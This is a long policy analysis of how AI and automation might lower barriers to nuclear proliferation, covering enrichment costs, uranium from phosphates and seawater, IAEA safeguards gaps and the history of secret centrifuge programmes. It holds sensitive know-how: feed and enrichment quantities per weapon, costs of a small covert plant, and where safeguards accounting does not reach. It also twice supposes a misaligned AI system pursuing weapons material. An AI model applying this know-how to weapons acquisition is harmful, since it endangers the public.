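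Slakey and Cohen argued in 2010 that SILEX would save electricity customers too little to justify the risk, and that the NRC should carry out its own assessment. Their economic argument is strong because enrichment makes up no more than about 5% of the cost of nuclear electricity. The danger of a smaller plant is harder to judge. Space and power already do little to limit a centrifuge plant sized for one weapon, so a more compact method would make little difference at that scale.

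### A new round of building

The United States and China are now adding capacity quickly. American reactor owners bought 12.7 million SWU in 2025, 23% of it American and 26% Russian. The waivers that still allow Russian imports end in January 2028. To help fill the gap, the Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion in contracts to three companies in January 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026). One of them, a newcomer called General Matter, applied in September for a licence to build a $1.5 billion plant, also at Paducah, and plans to ask next year for permission to make fuel enriched above the usual 5%.

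The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) lists the larger projects. Urenco intends to expand its New Mexico plant from 4.65 million SWU a year in April 2026 to 7.1 million by 2036, and the French company Orano plans a plant in Tennessee with a capacity of 7.4 million. With Paducah's 6 million, and without counting General Matter, the total would be 20.5 million SWU a year, over 60% more than American reactor owners bought in 2025. Some of these plants may never open, but if most do, another glut could push prices down again without any improvement in technology.

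China started from a lower base and has moved faster. In *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, Zhang (2015) estimated the country's civilian centrifuge capacity at 4.5 million SWU a year. Zhang (2026) expects about 14.4 million by late 2026 or 2027, apparently without counting a new plant at Emeishan that would bring the total to about 16 million. Satellite images show that China began three plants in late 2024 and finished their main buildings between December 2025 and April 2026. Zhang estimates that each will produce 1.5 to 2 million SWU a year and could start operating as early as late 2026. Urenco began work on a 2.1 million SWU addition in New Mexico in August 2026 and expects its first output in 2032. Both countries are building centrifuge plants of similar size, so the gap of several years probably has more to do with licensing, the supply of machines and willingness to build ahead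 of demand than with the basic technology.

The New Mexico addition also gives some reason to doubt that costs will keep falling. Power Magazine's *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* describes the project as a multibillion-dollar investment. If that means at least $2 billion, the addition will cost $950 or more per SWU of annual capacity, compared with about $530 for the original plant. Inflation accounts for only part of the increase. Two rough figures from one site can't rule out a learning curve, in which cost drops by a roughly constant percentage each time an industry's total output doubles. But the price record doesn't establish one either, because it reflects a change of method together with more expensive electricity, gluts and the closure of old plants.

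### What a first small plant would cost

At the average 2025 price, the 5,400 SWU for one weapon would cost about $590,000, though no commercial enricher would knowingly sell enrichment for that purpose. The market price matters little to a weapons programme, because halving it would save less than $300,000 per bomb. A government that wants a secret plant has to worry instead about the cost of getting its first plant to work.

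Kemp's figure of $20 million for a plant that makes one weapon's worth a year works out to about $3,700 per SWU of annual capacity, roughly seven times the figure for Urenco's original New Mexico plant. A small builder can't spread the cost of tooling, testing and mistakes over millions of SWU. Government requirements can raise costs much further. The Arms Control Association's *No Rush to Enrich* reports that the US nuclear weapons agency estimated it might spend up to $11.3 billion to enrich uranium with large American centrifuges to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. That plant would be far larger than Kemp's and would have to meet American government standards, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of a minimal secret plant.

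Acton's estimate is a more serious challenge to Kemp's. Acton thinks that developing the technology to enrich uranium "on a meaningful scale" would probably cost at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs and illicitly acquired parts. That is more than ten times Kemp's figure. The estimates may differ because Kemp prices a plant, while Acton includes the work of developing the technology, perhaps for a larger plant. If both are roughly right about a small programme, development makes up more than nine-tenths of the total cost, and AI could save a great deal of money. If Kemp's figure already covers most of the development, AI could save much less. Neither Kemp nor Acton breaks down the costs in enough detail to show which is the case.

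A fall in cost from $300 million to $20 million would not be decisive for most states. A few hundred million dollars is the price of three or four modern fighter jets, and a government that wants a bomb can usually find that much. The fall would matter more to a company, or to an AI system with limited funds of its own.

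## Uranium from seawater, phosphates and low-grade rock

Enriching enough uranium for one weapon takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium. Weapons programmes normally get this uranium from mines, and governments track the mines and the trade in their output. But ordinary rock also contains a few grams of uranium per tonne, and the phosphate rock used for fertiliser often contains a hundred. The oceans hold some 4.5 billion tonnes, according to Nuclear News' *SuperCritical Materials licenses technology for uranium seawater extraction* (2026), while Nuclear Engineering International puts known resources on land at 7.9 million tonnes. If machines could collect uranium cheaply from these sources, a state, a firm or an AI system might not need a mine, and controls on mined uranium would matter much less.

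### How much water or rock one weapon needs

The amount of material a programme would have to process is the 6,062 kg of feed in the worked example divided by the concentration of uranium in each source. The last column allows for uranium that the process fails to capture. The 86% recovery rate for seawater comes from an American company's plan, and the 85% rate for phosphate comes from the record of past plants. The other rates are only illustrations.

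| Source | Uranium content | Needed at full recovery | Needed at lower recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seawater | 3.3 mg per cubic metre | 1.8 billion cubic metres | 2.1 billion at 86%, 18 billion at 10% |
| Ordinary rock | 4 g per tonne | 1.5 million tonnes | 3 million at 50% |
| Phosphate rock | 100 g per tonne | 61,000 tonnes | 71,000 at 85% |
| Low-grade uranium ore | 1,000 g per tonne | 6,100 tonnes | 6,700 at 90% |

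Spread over a year, 1.8 billion cubic metres of seawater is a flow of 58 cubic metres a second, a little less than the average flow of the Thames. CPNN's *China seeks to expand extraction of strategic minerals from seawater* reports that Chinese industry uses 193 billion tonnes of seawater for cooling each year, and 1.8 billion cubic metres is about 1% of that. The ordinary rock would form a solid cube about 80 metres on each side.

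### Why price hardly matters

A pound of uranium oxide cost $90.25 on 16 November 2026, up 10.5% since the start of the year, according to Lenta.ru's *Цены на важнейший для ядерной энергетики металл выросли* (2026). The price in long-term contracts had reached a record $96 by October, according to Kitco's *Uranium miners* (2026), a commentary by the investment firm Sprott. The November price equals about $235 per kilogram of uranium, so the feed for one weapon would cost $1.4 million.

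At today's price, the uranium feed for one weapon costs about $1.4 million. That is more than twice the market price of the enrichment, but still a small part of the cost of a weapons programme. It is 7% of Kemp's figure of $20 million for a small centrifuge plant, and less than half a per cent of a $300 million programme, which is around the bottom of Acton's range. If uranium cost six times as much, the feed for one weapon would still cost only about $8.5 million. Price matters more for an arsenal, because feed for 20 weapons a year would cost $28 million annually at today's price, and one year's feed could cost more than a cheap plant.

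Cheaper extraction could therefore save a one-weapon programme at most $1.4 million. The bigger attraction would be getting uranium without buying it from a supplier or having inspectors count it.

### Phosphates, the proven source

Fertiliser companies recovered about 20,000 tonnes of uranium up to the 1990s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium from Phosphates*, and at times supplied a fifth of American output. The IAEA's *Recovery of Uranium from Phosphate Ores* (2025) lists 17 past plants in five places. The largest could recover up to 288 tonnes a year, and the smallest, in Taiwan, could recover 10 tonnes, which is still more than is needed for a single weapon.

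Fertiliser sales paid for the mining, and nobody would dig up the rock for its uranium alone. The US Geological Survey (USGS 2026) puts phosphate rock at about $100 a tonne, so the 71,000 tonnes in the table would be worth $7 million, five times the value of the uranium for one weapon. A large fertiliser plant processes 500,000 to 2 million tonnes of rock a year, so it would get through that much in two to seven weeks. The IAEA estimates that phosphate mining brings up nearly 14,000 tonnes of uranium a year worldwide, enough feed for about 2,300 weapons. Most of that uranium ends up in fertiliser and is spread on fields.

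Uranium concentrations vary widely. Rock from Minjingu in Tanzania averages 390 grams of uranium per tonne, while Chinese rock averages 27. A programme using Chinese rock would therefore need nearly four times the tonnage in the table.

The best of the old American plants spent $16 to $22 per pound on operations, royalties and related costs in 1979 dollars. That is about $185 to $255 per kilogram of uranium today, excluding the cost of building the plant. Such plants would be marginal at the November 2026 price. A newer process called PhosEnergy looks cheaper. Its developers estimated in 2015 that a $120 million plant could recover 155 tonnes a year at an operating cost of $21 per pound. Adding a tenth of the construction cost to each year's operating costs brings the total to roughly $180 per kilogram in today's money, which is below the market price. But the process has run only in a pilot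 plant, for ten weeks at a stretch, and its owners cut back spending in 2019 because the uranium price was too low. India is setting up a commercial-scale plant at Paradeep, partly for strategic reasons.

From 1984 to 1991 Iraq recovered uranium from phosphates for a weapons programme at its Al Qaim fertiliser plant. The recovery unit could produce 87 tonnes of uranium a year but made only about 109 tonnes in all, which was still enough feed for 18 weapons. Foreign governments knew about the plant but not how much it made. In November 1990 the British defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that the government could not state the total because inspectors did not cover yellowcake, the uranium concentrate that such plants produce (Hansard, 1990). A month later another defence minister, Alan Clark, spoke in Parliament of "minute quantities" of uranium at the site. Bombing in the 1991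 war badly damaged the plant, and Iraq had not repaired it by late 1992 (Hansard, 1992).

Iraq had other sources of uranium besides Al Qaim. The country's last major stockpile, about 600 tons of yellowcake, reached Canada in 2008 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2011), and Al Qaim could have supplied only around a fifth of it. Iraq had enough uranium feed for dozens of weapons but never enriched enough for one, so a shortage of feed did not hold the programme back.

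### Seawater, still at the kilogram scale

In February 2026 the Chinese state nuclear company CNNC announced that it had extracted kilogram-level quantities of uranium from the open sea, according to GMT8 Press' *China has realized kilogram-level uranium extraction from seawater* (2026). The uranium feed for one weapon is about 6,000 times as much. CNNC used a test platform in the South China Sea, and World Nuclear News' *CNNC launches test platform to extract uranium from seawater* had earlier reported its launch. TechRadar's *China just announced it extracted 1000g of uranium from just seawater* noted that the announcement gave no figures for efficiency, energy use or cost.

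Chinese planners had hoped to be further along. Chen's *Can the ocean fuel China's nuclear boom?* reported a plan for a plant that would produce tonnes of uranium a year, with construction possibly starting in 2026. China's natural resources ministry reported the kilogram-scale result in June 2026. CGTN (2026) then described the aim for 2026 to 2030 as improving the equipment and building up "technological reserves", which sounds more like research than construction.

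The American project is much bigger but still mainly at the planning stage. SuperCritical Materials, a Texas start-up, licensed a US national laboratory's fibre for collecting uranium from seawater. World Nuclear News' *The challenge of securing uranium from seawater* (2026) gives the company's design for one industrial plant: 10,000 tonnes of fibre a year, 250 cubic kilometres of water and 1.85 million pounds of product. If those are pounds of oxide, the usual unit, the plant would make about 710 tonnes of uranium a year, enough feed for 117 weapons. The company hopes to decide on investment in 2029 and open the plant in 2033.

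These figures are optimistic. That much seawater contains only about 825 tonnes of uranium, so the fibre would have to catch 86% of it, and each kilogram of fibre would have to collect about 71 grams a year. In sea tests described by the World Economic Forum (2016), an earlier American fibre collected a little over 6 grams per kilogram in 56 days. Even if that fibre could be reused all year without wear or downtime, it would collect only about 39 grams per kilogram. The company plans to use the Gulf of Mexico, where it expects water 10°C warmer to raise recovery by half, but that would bring the total only to about 59 grams. The design therefore needs a better fibre or better conditions than in those tests. The company is also still finding out whether its system can survive at sea. The Northern Miner's *SuperCritical tests seawater uranium system* (2026) reported in September that the University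 of Michigan would test the system's mechanical strength.

Cost estimates have dropped quickly, but the evidence for them is thin. R&D World reported that an older analysis for the US Department of Energy put the cost at about $300 a pound, down from $560 for an earlier Japanese method. The $300 figure equals $660 to $780 per kilogram, depending on whether the pounds were of uranium or oxide, or about three times today's market price. Hackaday's *Bipolar uranium extraction from seawater with ultra low cell voltage* (2025) describes a method by Wang and colleagues with a claimed cost of $83 per kilogram. Human Progress' *New way to pull uranium from water can help nuclear power push* reports that this estimate came from tests with about one litre of seawater in the system at a time, and gives $205 for methods that use absorbent materials. Laboratory estimates are a poor guide to the costs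 of moorings, ships, storms or marine growth. SuperCritical says it could make a profit at today's price, but nobody has yet tested that claim with a plant.

A weapons programme could afford any of these prices, but it would need a large operation at sea. At the rate in the 2016 tests, collecting 6 tonnes of uranium in a single 56-day soak would take about 1,000 tonnes of fibre, which would have to be spread through moving water and then hauled out for processing. A programme could use less fibre, but it would have to keep its equipment in the sea for longer.

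### Ordinary rock

No company extracts uranium from ordinary rock, because even the poorest deposits that attract investors are much richer. The Marenica project in Namibia, for example, has 180 parts per million of uranium oxide, according to Mining Weekly's *Marenica project's mineral resource increases to 52.8Mlbs* (2026). That is about 150 parts per million of uranium, nearly 40 times the figure for ordinary rock in the table.

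If digging, crushing and treating rock cost only $10 a tonne, 1.5 million tonnes would cost $15 million, or about $2,500 per kilogram of uranium even if all the uranium were recovered. That is more than ten times the market price. Automation would have to cut the total cost to about $1 a tonne to compete with an ordinary uranium mine. A state in a hurry might accept the higher price, but it would also have to run a large quarry for a year and find somewhere to put nearly all the rock afterwards.

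### Where IAEA accounting begins

Full safeguards accounting starts when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment and leaves the plant that purified it, not when it is mined. According to a 2015 Stimson Center analysis, the IAEA long took this to mean the output of conversion plants, which turn yellowcake into the form that enrichment plants use. In 2003 the agency moved the starting point to an earlier stage of purification. By 2015 it was considering extending full accounting to very pure concentrates from mills, partly because some suppliers were advertising their product as pure enough for making fuel and partly because past programmes had exploited the gap.

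Before that point, an ordinary safeguards agreement requires a state to report only imports and exports of uranium for nuclear use. The state must report exports of phosphate rock containing traces of uranium only if it is selling the rock for nuclear purposes. A state without an Additional Protocol can therefore produce yellowcake domestically, as Iraq did, without detailed IAEA accounting.

The Additional Protocol narrows this gap by requiring a state to report the location, operating status, capacity and current production of its uranium mines and concentration plants (*Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*, 1999). Guidance from the US Department of Energy (2021) also lists holdings, imports and exports of uranium above set amounts. US Commerce Department guidance applies the reporting duty to mines that have produced uranium as a by-product. A fertiliser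 plant that recovers uranium would count as a concentration plant, but one that leaves the uranium in its fertiliser would not.

The IAEA's *Uranium* (2018) stated that inspectors verify activities at uranium mines only in countries with an additional protocol in force, which at the time included every country with a working uranium mine. They did not include every country with a phosphate industry, and dozens of states still have no additional protocol.

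Yellowcake must still be converted and then enriched to become weapons material. Hamilton told Parliament in 1990 that Iraq would need a plant for each step, so secret uranium helps a secret programme only if those plants also stay hidden.

### What automation would change

Recovering uranium from phosphates already weakens control over uranium supply, even without AI. Plants did this on an industrial scale decades ago, fertiliser sales pay for the mining, and the IAEA thinks a fertiliser plant could add a recovery unit in two to three years, whereas a new uranium mine takes 10 to 15. Automation might make the unit cheaper or reduce its staff, but a state with a fertiliser industry could already afford one. Wider use of the Additional Protocol would do more to strengthen control over this source than limits on AI would.

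Automation could make more difference to mining and seawater extraction. World Nuclear News' *China's largest uranium mining project enters production* describes an automated, remotely controlled project in Inner Mongolia that produced its first uranium a year after construction began. The project shows that much of the control of uranium production can already be centralised, although it had a known deposit and the backing of a rich state company. Robots that made fibre, tended moorings and repaired equipment could similarly lower the cost of seawater uranium. They would not change the concentration of uranium in seawater, so the volumes in the table would stay the same.

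Seawater would matter most to a coastal state with no uranium, no phosphate industry and no willing supplier. Today such a state would need a marine operation much larger than any trial so far, which would probably be visible to ships and satellites. If power companies came to depend on seawater uranium, the fibres and equipment for extracting it could become ordinary commercial goods, and a small operation would stand out less. Governments would then need to extend the reporting rules for mines to seawater plants.

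A firm or a misaligned AI system would gain less than a state from any of these sources, because it would have to control a fertiliser plant, a quarry or a stretch of sea in some government's territory for months. That would become easier only if automated industry made operations of this size routine.

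## What past national programmes show about skill and organisation

Iraq's programme failed even though it had plenty of uranium, while other countries built working centrifuges with small teams and modest workshops. Skill and organisation seem to explain much of the difference. AI could supply both without robots, so past programmes give some idea of how much its help would matter.

### Kemp's survey of centrifuge programmes

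The main source is a 2014 study by Kemp. Kemp told MIT News that the work involved studying the history of 21 centrifuge programmes, interviewing technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and examining what it takes to build a centrifuge. The study also draws on formerly secret American and British government studies. Kemp concludes that technology was once a real barrier but slowly ceased to be one in the 1970s and 1980s, and now believes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge, even without foreign help.

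Accounts of the study give different totals. The article's abstract refers to twenty countries and the interview to 21 programmes, which is consistent if one country had two. Nextgov reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 built enrichment facilities without outside help and that several others could have done so. The two figures seem to count slightly different things, and both may be right, since a country could receive some foreign help and still need few people. On either figure, about two-thirds of the countries succeeded with minimal resources or without outside help.

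The next country to try might not have such good odds. Governments tend to start centrifuge programmes when they think they can finish them, so the countries in the study were probably more capable than average. A government that tried in secret and gave up early may have left no record, and counting such failures would lower the share. Counting unknown successes would raise it, although a programme that produced a bomb would be hard to keep out of the histories for long. The directors also had reasons to describe their work as home-grown, including pride and, in some cases, a wish to protect suppliers. A country that has developed a centrifuge may still be unable to keep thousands of them running, as Japan found.

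According to the National Security Archive, the US Atomic Energy Commission once asked its contractor Union Carbide to predict whether countries could secretly develop centrifuge plants for weapons. The company concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could, but that it would need help from a more experienced country to do so quickly.

By then the United States had been trying for some time to keep the technology from spreading. The National Security Archive also recounts that in 1954 Brazil secretly sent chemists to occupied West Germany to learn about centrifuges and tried to buy some from a German firm. The American occupation authorities refused to allow the sale, although the machines would have taken many years to make enough material for a weapon. The refusal delayed Brazil but did not stop it from developing its own centrifuges decades later.

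Kemp does not want to abolish such controls. Jenkins explains that they force a country to develop centrifuges itself and spend time finding out what went wrong. They can also prevent it from obtaining the best centrifuges.

The exceptions are countries that cannot run a research programme, such as Libya and possibly Iraq. In the MIT News interview, Kemp blamed their politics, bureaucracy and culture, and expected the same weakness to hold back a few future programmes. Technology controls help most in these cases, because they add difficulties for organisations that are already struggling.

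### Why borrowed designs did not save time

Montgomery's essay *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* offers a way to analyse this weakness by dividing the spread of a technology into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | What happens | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Export controls, sabotage, cyber security, monitoring |
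| Adoption | They put it into production or wide use | Tacit knowledge, complexity, a weak industrial base, an immature organisation |
| Integration | They change their existing programme to fit it | Poor governance, dependence on foreign parts, lack of motivation |
| Stabilisation | Other countries respond and try to contain the effects | Arms control, stronger norms, measures to build confidence |

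Obtaining a design is only the first stage. A blueprint seldom explains its designers' choices, and it often assumes industries or skills the new owner lacks. Integration depends partly on the type of government. Montgomery cites research finding that non-military regimes built around a single leader seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they govern badly. Countries also shared sensitive nuclear technology at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success, and the governments that ask for help are often the least able to use it.

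The essay's main case is the network run by A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who stole centrifuge plans from Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The essay uses this case to argue that access to technology is not enough to produce bombs quickly. Urenco had already abandoned the stolen design, and the plans were incomplete and partly wrong. Pakistan dropped the simpler centrifuge it had been working on in favour of Khan's and had to redo all its enrichment plans. Kemp estimates that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simpler machines that countries developed themselves.

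That comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by the stolen plans. The average presumably covers only programmes that finished, since a failed one has no completion date. Many of those programmes were also in countries with more industry than Pakistan had in the 1970s. Pakistan might well have needed more than two years for the simpler machine. Still, the stolen plans don't seem to have saved it any time.

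This is hard to reconcile with Union Carbide's prediction that foreign help would speed a programme up, especially since the National Security Archive cites Pakistan and Iran as examples of that prediction coming true. Part of the explanation may be that Khan brought back documents, whereas Union Carbide was thinking of assistance from countries with experience. Someone who has built the machine can point out a mistake in the drawings that might take years to discover from the drawings alone. Whether AI would help a programme therefore depends on whether it works more like a set of documents or more like an experienced colleague.

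The later customers had mixed results. Iran realised that its first centrifuge was poorly designed but could not test a new design until 2009. Libya never got a working plant. Khan said that the two countries "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". North Korea had more success because it chose a better design and quickly learned to make the parts at home, probably by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not bring that test forward.

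Montgomery concludes that the spread of these centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation, because the programmes were slow and their shared parts helped intelligence agencies expose the network. That conclusion now looks too optimistic. North Korea and Iran both started with designs from Khan. North Korea may be making enough highly enriched uranium for more than a dozen weapons a year, and Iran had accumulated a stock of near weapons-grade uranium before the strikes of 2025. The network's record is good evidence that borrowed designs do not produce a bomb quickly, but much weaker evidence that they make little difference over thirty years.

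Using this network as the test case also creates a selection problem. Analysts can study it in detail because intelligence agencies penetrated it. A supplier who stayed hidden would not appear in the literature, and that supplier's customers might have done better. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea also all drew on the same flawed source, so they are not four independent trials.

### The dispute over AI

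Allison and Herzog think these cases are a poor guide to AI because they concern hardware, whereas language models are general tools. Companies train models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for those abilities, and the models gain some competence in weapons-related physics even if nobody sets out to build a nuclear model. Allison and Herzog warn that in the worst case the leading systems could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years, including in tacit knowledge.

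They cite Ukraine, where drone-racing enthusiasts became the core of the army's drone operations, to show how civilian skill can turn into military skill. The comparison is limited because the racers had spent years flying the kind of machine the army needed, while people who use a chatbot at work have no similar experience with centrifuges. They can ask better questions than a novice and may get excellent answers, but someone still has to do the work and notice when it goes wrong.

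Montgomery expects emerging technologies, including AI, to have little net effect, but barely discusses AI as a source of expert advice. The essay mentions that AI could speed up the prototyping of centrifuge parts and produce convincing fakes to hide a secret programme, and otherwise treats AI mainly as a tool for finding such programmes. The scepticism about AI expertise is therefore an extrapolation from older technologies, and it is more convincing for some of the four stages than for others.

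Export controls can stop a shipment of machine parts, but at the diffusion stage they do little to stop a government from using a commercial AI model or downloading an open one.

Adoption is harder to judge, because "tacit knowledge" covers more than one thing. Montgomery uses the term for skill that nobody can put into words, such as riding a bicycle, and a model that learned from text would have difficulty teaching it. But much of what was missing from Khan's plans was the reasoning behind particular choices, which Urenco's engineers could have explained if they had been there to ask. A capable AI system might reconstruct that reasoning from general engineering knowledge, or suggest why a test failed. In that respect it would be more like the experienced colleague than the stolen drawings. Manual skill would still have to come from practice or from robots.

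AI looks least useful at the integration stage. Pakistan lost time partly because its plans had gaps, which a good adviser could have helped with. It also lost time because it abandoned a simpler machine midway through the programme. Its uranium and plutonium teams competed with each other, and Khan worked with little or no oversight. An AI system could have advised against the switch, but somebody in Islamabad would still have had to overrule Khan.

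Khan found that Libya lacked infrastructure and trained staff as well as know-how. AI could supply much of the know-how and perhaps replace some of the trained staff, but it could not replace the infrastructure. Montgomery adds that Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip. If so, better advice would have done little for a government that was unsure whether it wanted the programme to succeed.

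North Korea is hard to reconcile with the argument from weak institutions. It is poor and isolated, and one family has ruled it since its foundation, yet it chose sensibly among the available designs and built an enrichment industry. Bad government evidently does not rule out success when the leadership is determined to get a weapon and lets its engineers work without interference. But North Korea did this without modern AI, so its success can't show that AI would be decisive.

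Montgomery expects other countries to respond to AI as they responded to earlier shocks. Governments tightened export controls after they discovered Iraq's secret programme, and again after they exposed the Khan network. The essay calls this "quasi-homeostasis", the political scientist Robert Jervis's term for the tendency of each side's reactions to keep the overall balance roughly steady. But governments acted only after they had discovered a failure, and it took a war to discover Iraq's programme. If AI shortened a programme by several years, governments might not respond until the first weapon had been built.

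### How much time AI could save

The development times put a rough limit on how much an AI adviser could contribute. If a competent country takes about two years to develop a simple centrifuge, even perfect advice cannot save it more than two years at that step. The saving would be smaller in practice, because people still have to make and test parts. The six-person Australian team needed about six years, so a very small group might save more. Pakistan took four years longer than the average, and at least some of that delay was avoidable. With good advice and management, Libya might have succeeded in building a plant.

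AI could therefore help badly run programmes more than well-run ones. This is worrying because regimes built around one leader seek nuclear weapons more often than others and have failed more often. If AI improved their management, it would help governments that want a bomb but have so far been unable to make one. But these governments might waste it, because a leader who ignores engineers can also ignore software, and officials who are afraid to report bad news may give an AI system false progress reports.

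There is almost no historical evidence about small groups. In Kemp's cases, a state backed the work and could provide a site, money and legal protection. The Australian example suggests that small size need not prevent a group from developing a centrifuge, but it does not show that six people without a government could obtain the uranium, build a plant and run it undisturbed. Even if AI supplied nearly all the expertise such a group lacked, the group might still be far from a weapon.

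### Capable states have mostly chosen not to

Many of the countries that could build a nuclear weapon have decided not to. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but went no further. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that know how to make weapons material but have not built weapons. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany as countries that explored the idea without going much further, and Brazil and Argentina as countries that pursued it in a limited way. Most of these governments seem to have lacked a clear reason to continue.

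Kemp gave MIT News several explanations. Most of these states have valuable economic and security ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation, and few face a threat serious enough to justify losing them. Many also regard doing without nuclear weapons as part of being a responsible country. Some seem content to keep the capability in reserve.

Writing in 2014, Jenkins credited the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself, counting only nine states known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining. Jenkins said that all but Iraq and Syria had chosen or been persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. That record is impressive, but the count must have left out North Korea, which joined the treaty, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

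Allison and Herzog argue that AI could weaken this restraint by making a bomb easier to attempt, so that states once put off by the complexity come to see it as feasible. This could be true of a country that has never attempted enrichment. It is less convincing for Italy or Sweden, which had already done the difficult development work when they stopped, and saving a year or two would not have given them a reason to continue.

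Countries that are able to build a bomb might decide to do so if their security changed. According to a 2025 workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California (CGSR 2025), threats to American allies in Europe and Asia are growing, doubts about American protection have returned, and one or more allies may soon cross the nuclear threshold, after which others could follow. The allies best placed to do so already have strong industries and plenty of engineers, so the next country to build a bomb could be one that hardly needed AI's help.

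Kemp's main recommendation is that governments work on the reasons countries want nuclear weapons, since controls on technology cannot hold forever. In the MIT News interview, Kemp suggested reducing the threats that states face and strengthening the norm against the bomb, so that a leader who sought one would be vilified at home and abroad. Kemp cited chemical weapons as a precedent, saying that the few dictators who built them were shunned and eventually fell. The precedent is weaker than Kemp suggests, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept enormous chemical arsenals for decades without suffering much for it.

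Allison and Herzog start from the opposite view of technology but reach a similar position. They think security guarantees tailored to particular countries are among the most effective ways to reduce the risk. If AI advances very quickly, they expect better detection to achieve less and would rely more on reducing demand for nuclear weapons and restricting the AI systems themselves.

Such policies work best on countries with alliances and trade to lose. Kemp acknowledged to MIT News that the difficult cases are isolated states such as North Korea, states such as Iran that believe they have made enemies of the great powers, and states that fear for their existence. The Harvard nuclear policy expert Matthew Bunn argues in Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* that the current war has increased Iran's desire for a weapon while setting its programme back. If Iran or another isolated state has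 to rebuild with fewer experts and damaged institutions, AI could help it much more than it would help Sweden or Japan, and offers of friendship or trade would be less likely to dissuade it.

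## Defectors, insiders and what is lost when few people are needed

Secret nuclear programmes have often come to light because somebody defected, took a foreign government's money or talked too freely. If AI and robots let a programme run with five people instead of fifty, foreign governments would have fewer chances to hear about it. How much information they would lose depends on who revealed past programmes and whether anything could replace those people as a source.

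### What gave past programmes away

| Programme | What first exposed it | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, Dimona reactor (1960) | A businessman's remark to American diplomats | Person |
| Israel, weapons work (1986) | Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, confirmed existing suspicions | Person |
| Iraq, secret enrichment (1991) | A defecting engineer or UN inspectors | Person and inspection |
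| Iraq, hidden records (1995) | The defection of Hussein Kamel, a former minister | Person |
| Iran, Natanz (2002) | Satellite images and purchases, Israeli spies, or Iranian dissidents | Disputed |
| Iran, Fordow (2009) | Western and Israeli agencies watched traffic at the site; first clue unclear | Surveillance |
| Khan network and Libya (2003) | Informants, then tracked parts aboard the ship BBC China | Person and procurement |
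| Syria, reactor (2007) | Unclear | Unknown |

Vanunu is the best-known insider on the list, but he was not the first source on Israel's weapons programme. He described it to the British press in 1986, and Israel then abducted him and convicted him of treason and espionage. According to the Wikipedia article *Nuclear espionage*, he confirmed what many people already believed. The United States had learned of the reactor at Dimona in 1960, without a defector. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, trace the discovery to an American businessman who heard about the reactor from an Israeli oil executive and told diplomats in Tel Aviv that summer. Later that year a visiting American professor learned that the project involved plutonium, and British and American military attachés photographed the site.

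The tip also came late, at least two years after digging began. Cohen and Burr argue that the project might not have survived if Washington had found it a year or two sooner, because American pressure could have made France and Norway stop supplying it.

Accounts differ on who exposed Iraq's secret enrichment program. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) says that UN inspectors discovered an enrichment factory that had brought Iraq within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb. But the Los Angeles Times' *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says* (1991) reported that a senior Iraqi scientist had driven up to an American checkpoint in May 1991 and asked for asylum. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* describes the first defector as an engineer who disclosed equipment that had almost entirely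 escaped detection. American analysts had discounted the enrichment method it used because they considered it slow and inefficient. These accounts are compatible if the defector told inspectors what to look for and they then found it.

Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan in August 1995. The journalist Robin Wright told PBS that many inspectors by then believed Iraq had handed over most of its weapons. Saddam realised that Kamel would talk, so he had inspectors taken to Kamel's chicken farm to see containers of documents that Iraq said it had just discovered. According to a 1995 report to the United Nations, Iraq surrendered hundreds of thousands of pages on its nuclear programme, having earlier explained why it had no relevant records on parts of it. Iraq's fear of what Kamel might say probably led it to reveal more than he did.

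His testimony also had problems. In UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995), a record of his interview with UN inspectors, Kamel denied that Iraq had ordered a crash programme to make a bomb after August 1990, although the Iraqi government had already admitted it. He called another Iraqi scientist who had left the country "a professional liar". He and the inspectors agreed that a document supposedly sent to him was a forgery. Outsiders can therefore have several informants on a programme and still be unsure whom to believe.

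Natanz is the most disputed case. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named secret sites at Natanz and Arak at a Washington press conference (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), Jeffrey Lewis argues that the exiles were repeating leaked information and got the details wrong. He cites a report that American agencies had been studying the sites for about a year, using satellite images and information on purchases, and had given the IAEA the coordinates by about June 2002.

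ProPublica, which interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials, reports instead that Israel's spy agency, Mossad, discovered the plant in 2000 and tipped off a dissident group. John Negroponte, a former US director of national intelligence, credited opponents of the regime inside Iran. Lewis disputed that too, noting in Arms Control Wonk (2007) that Negroponte did not yet hold the post in 2002. More than one agency may have found Natanz independently, and all of them have reasons to exaggerate their role or protect a source.

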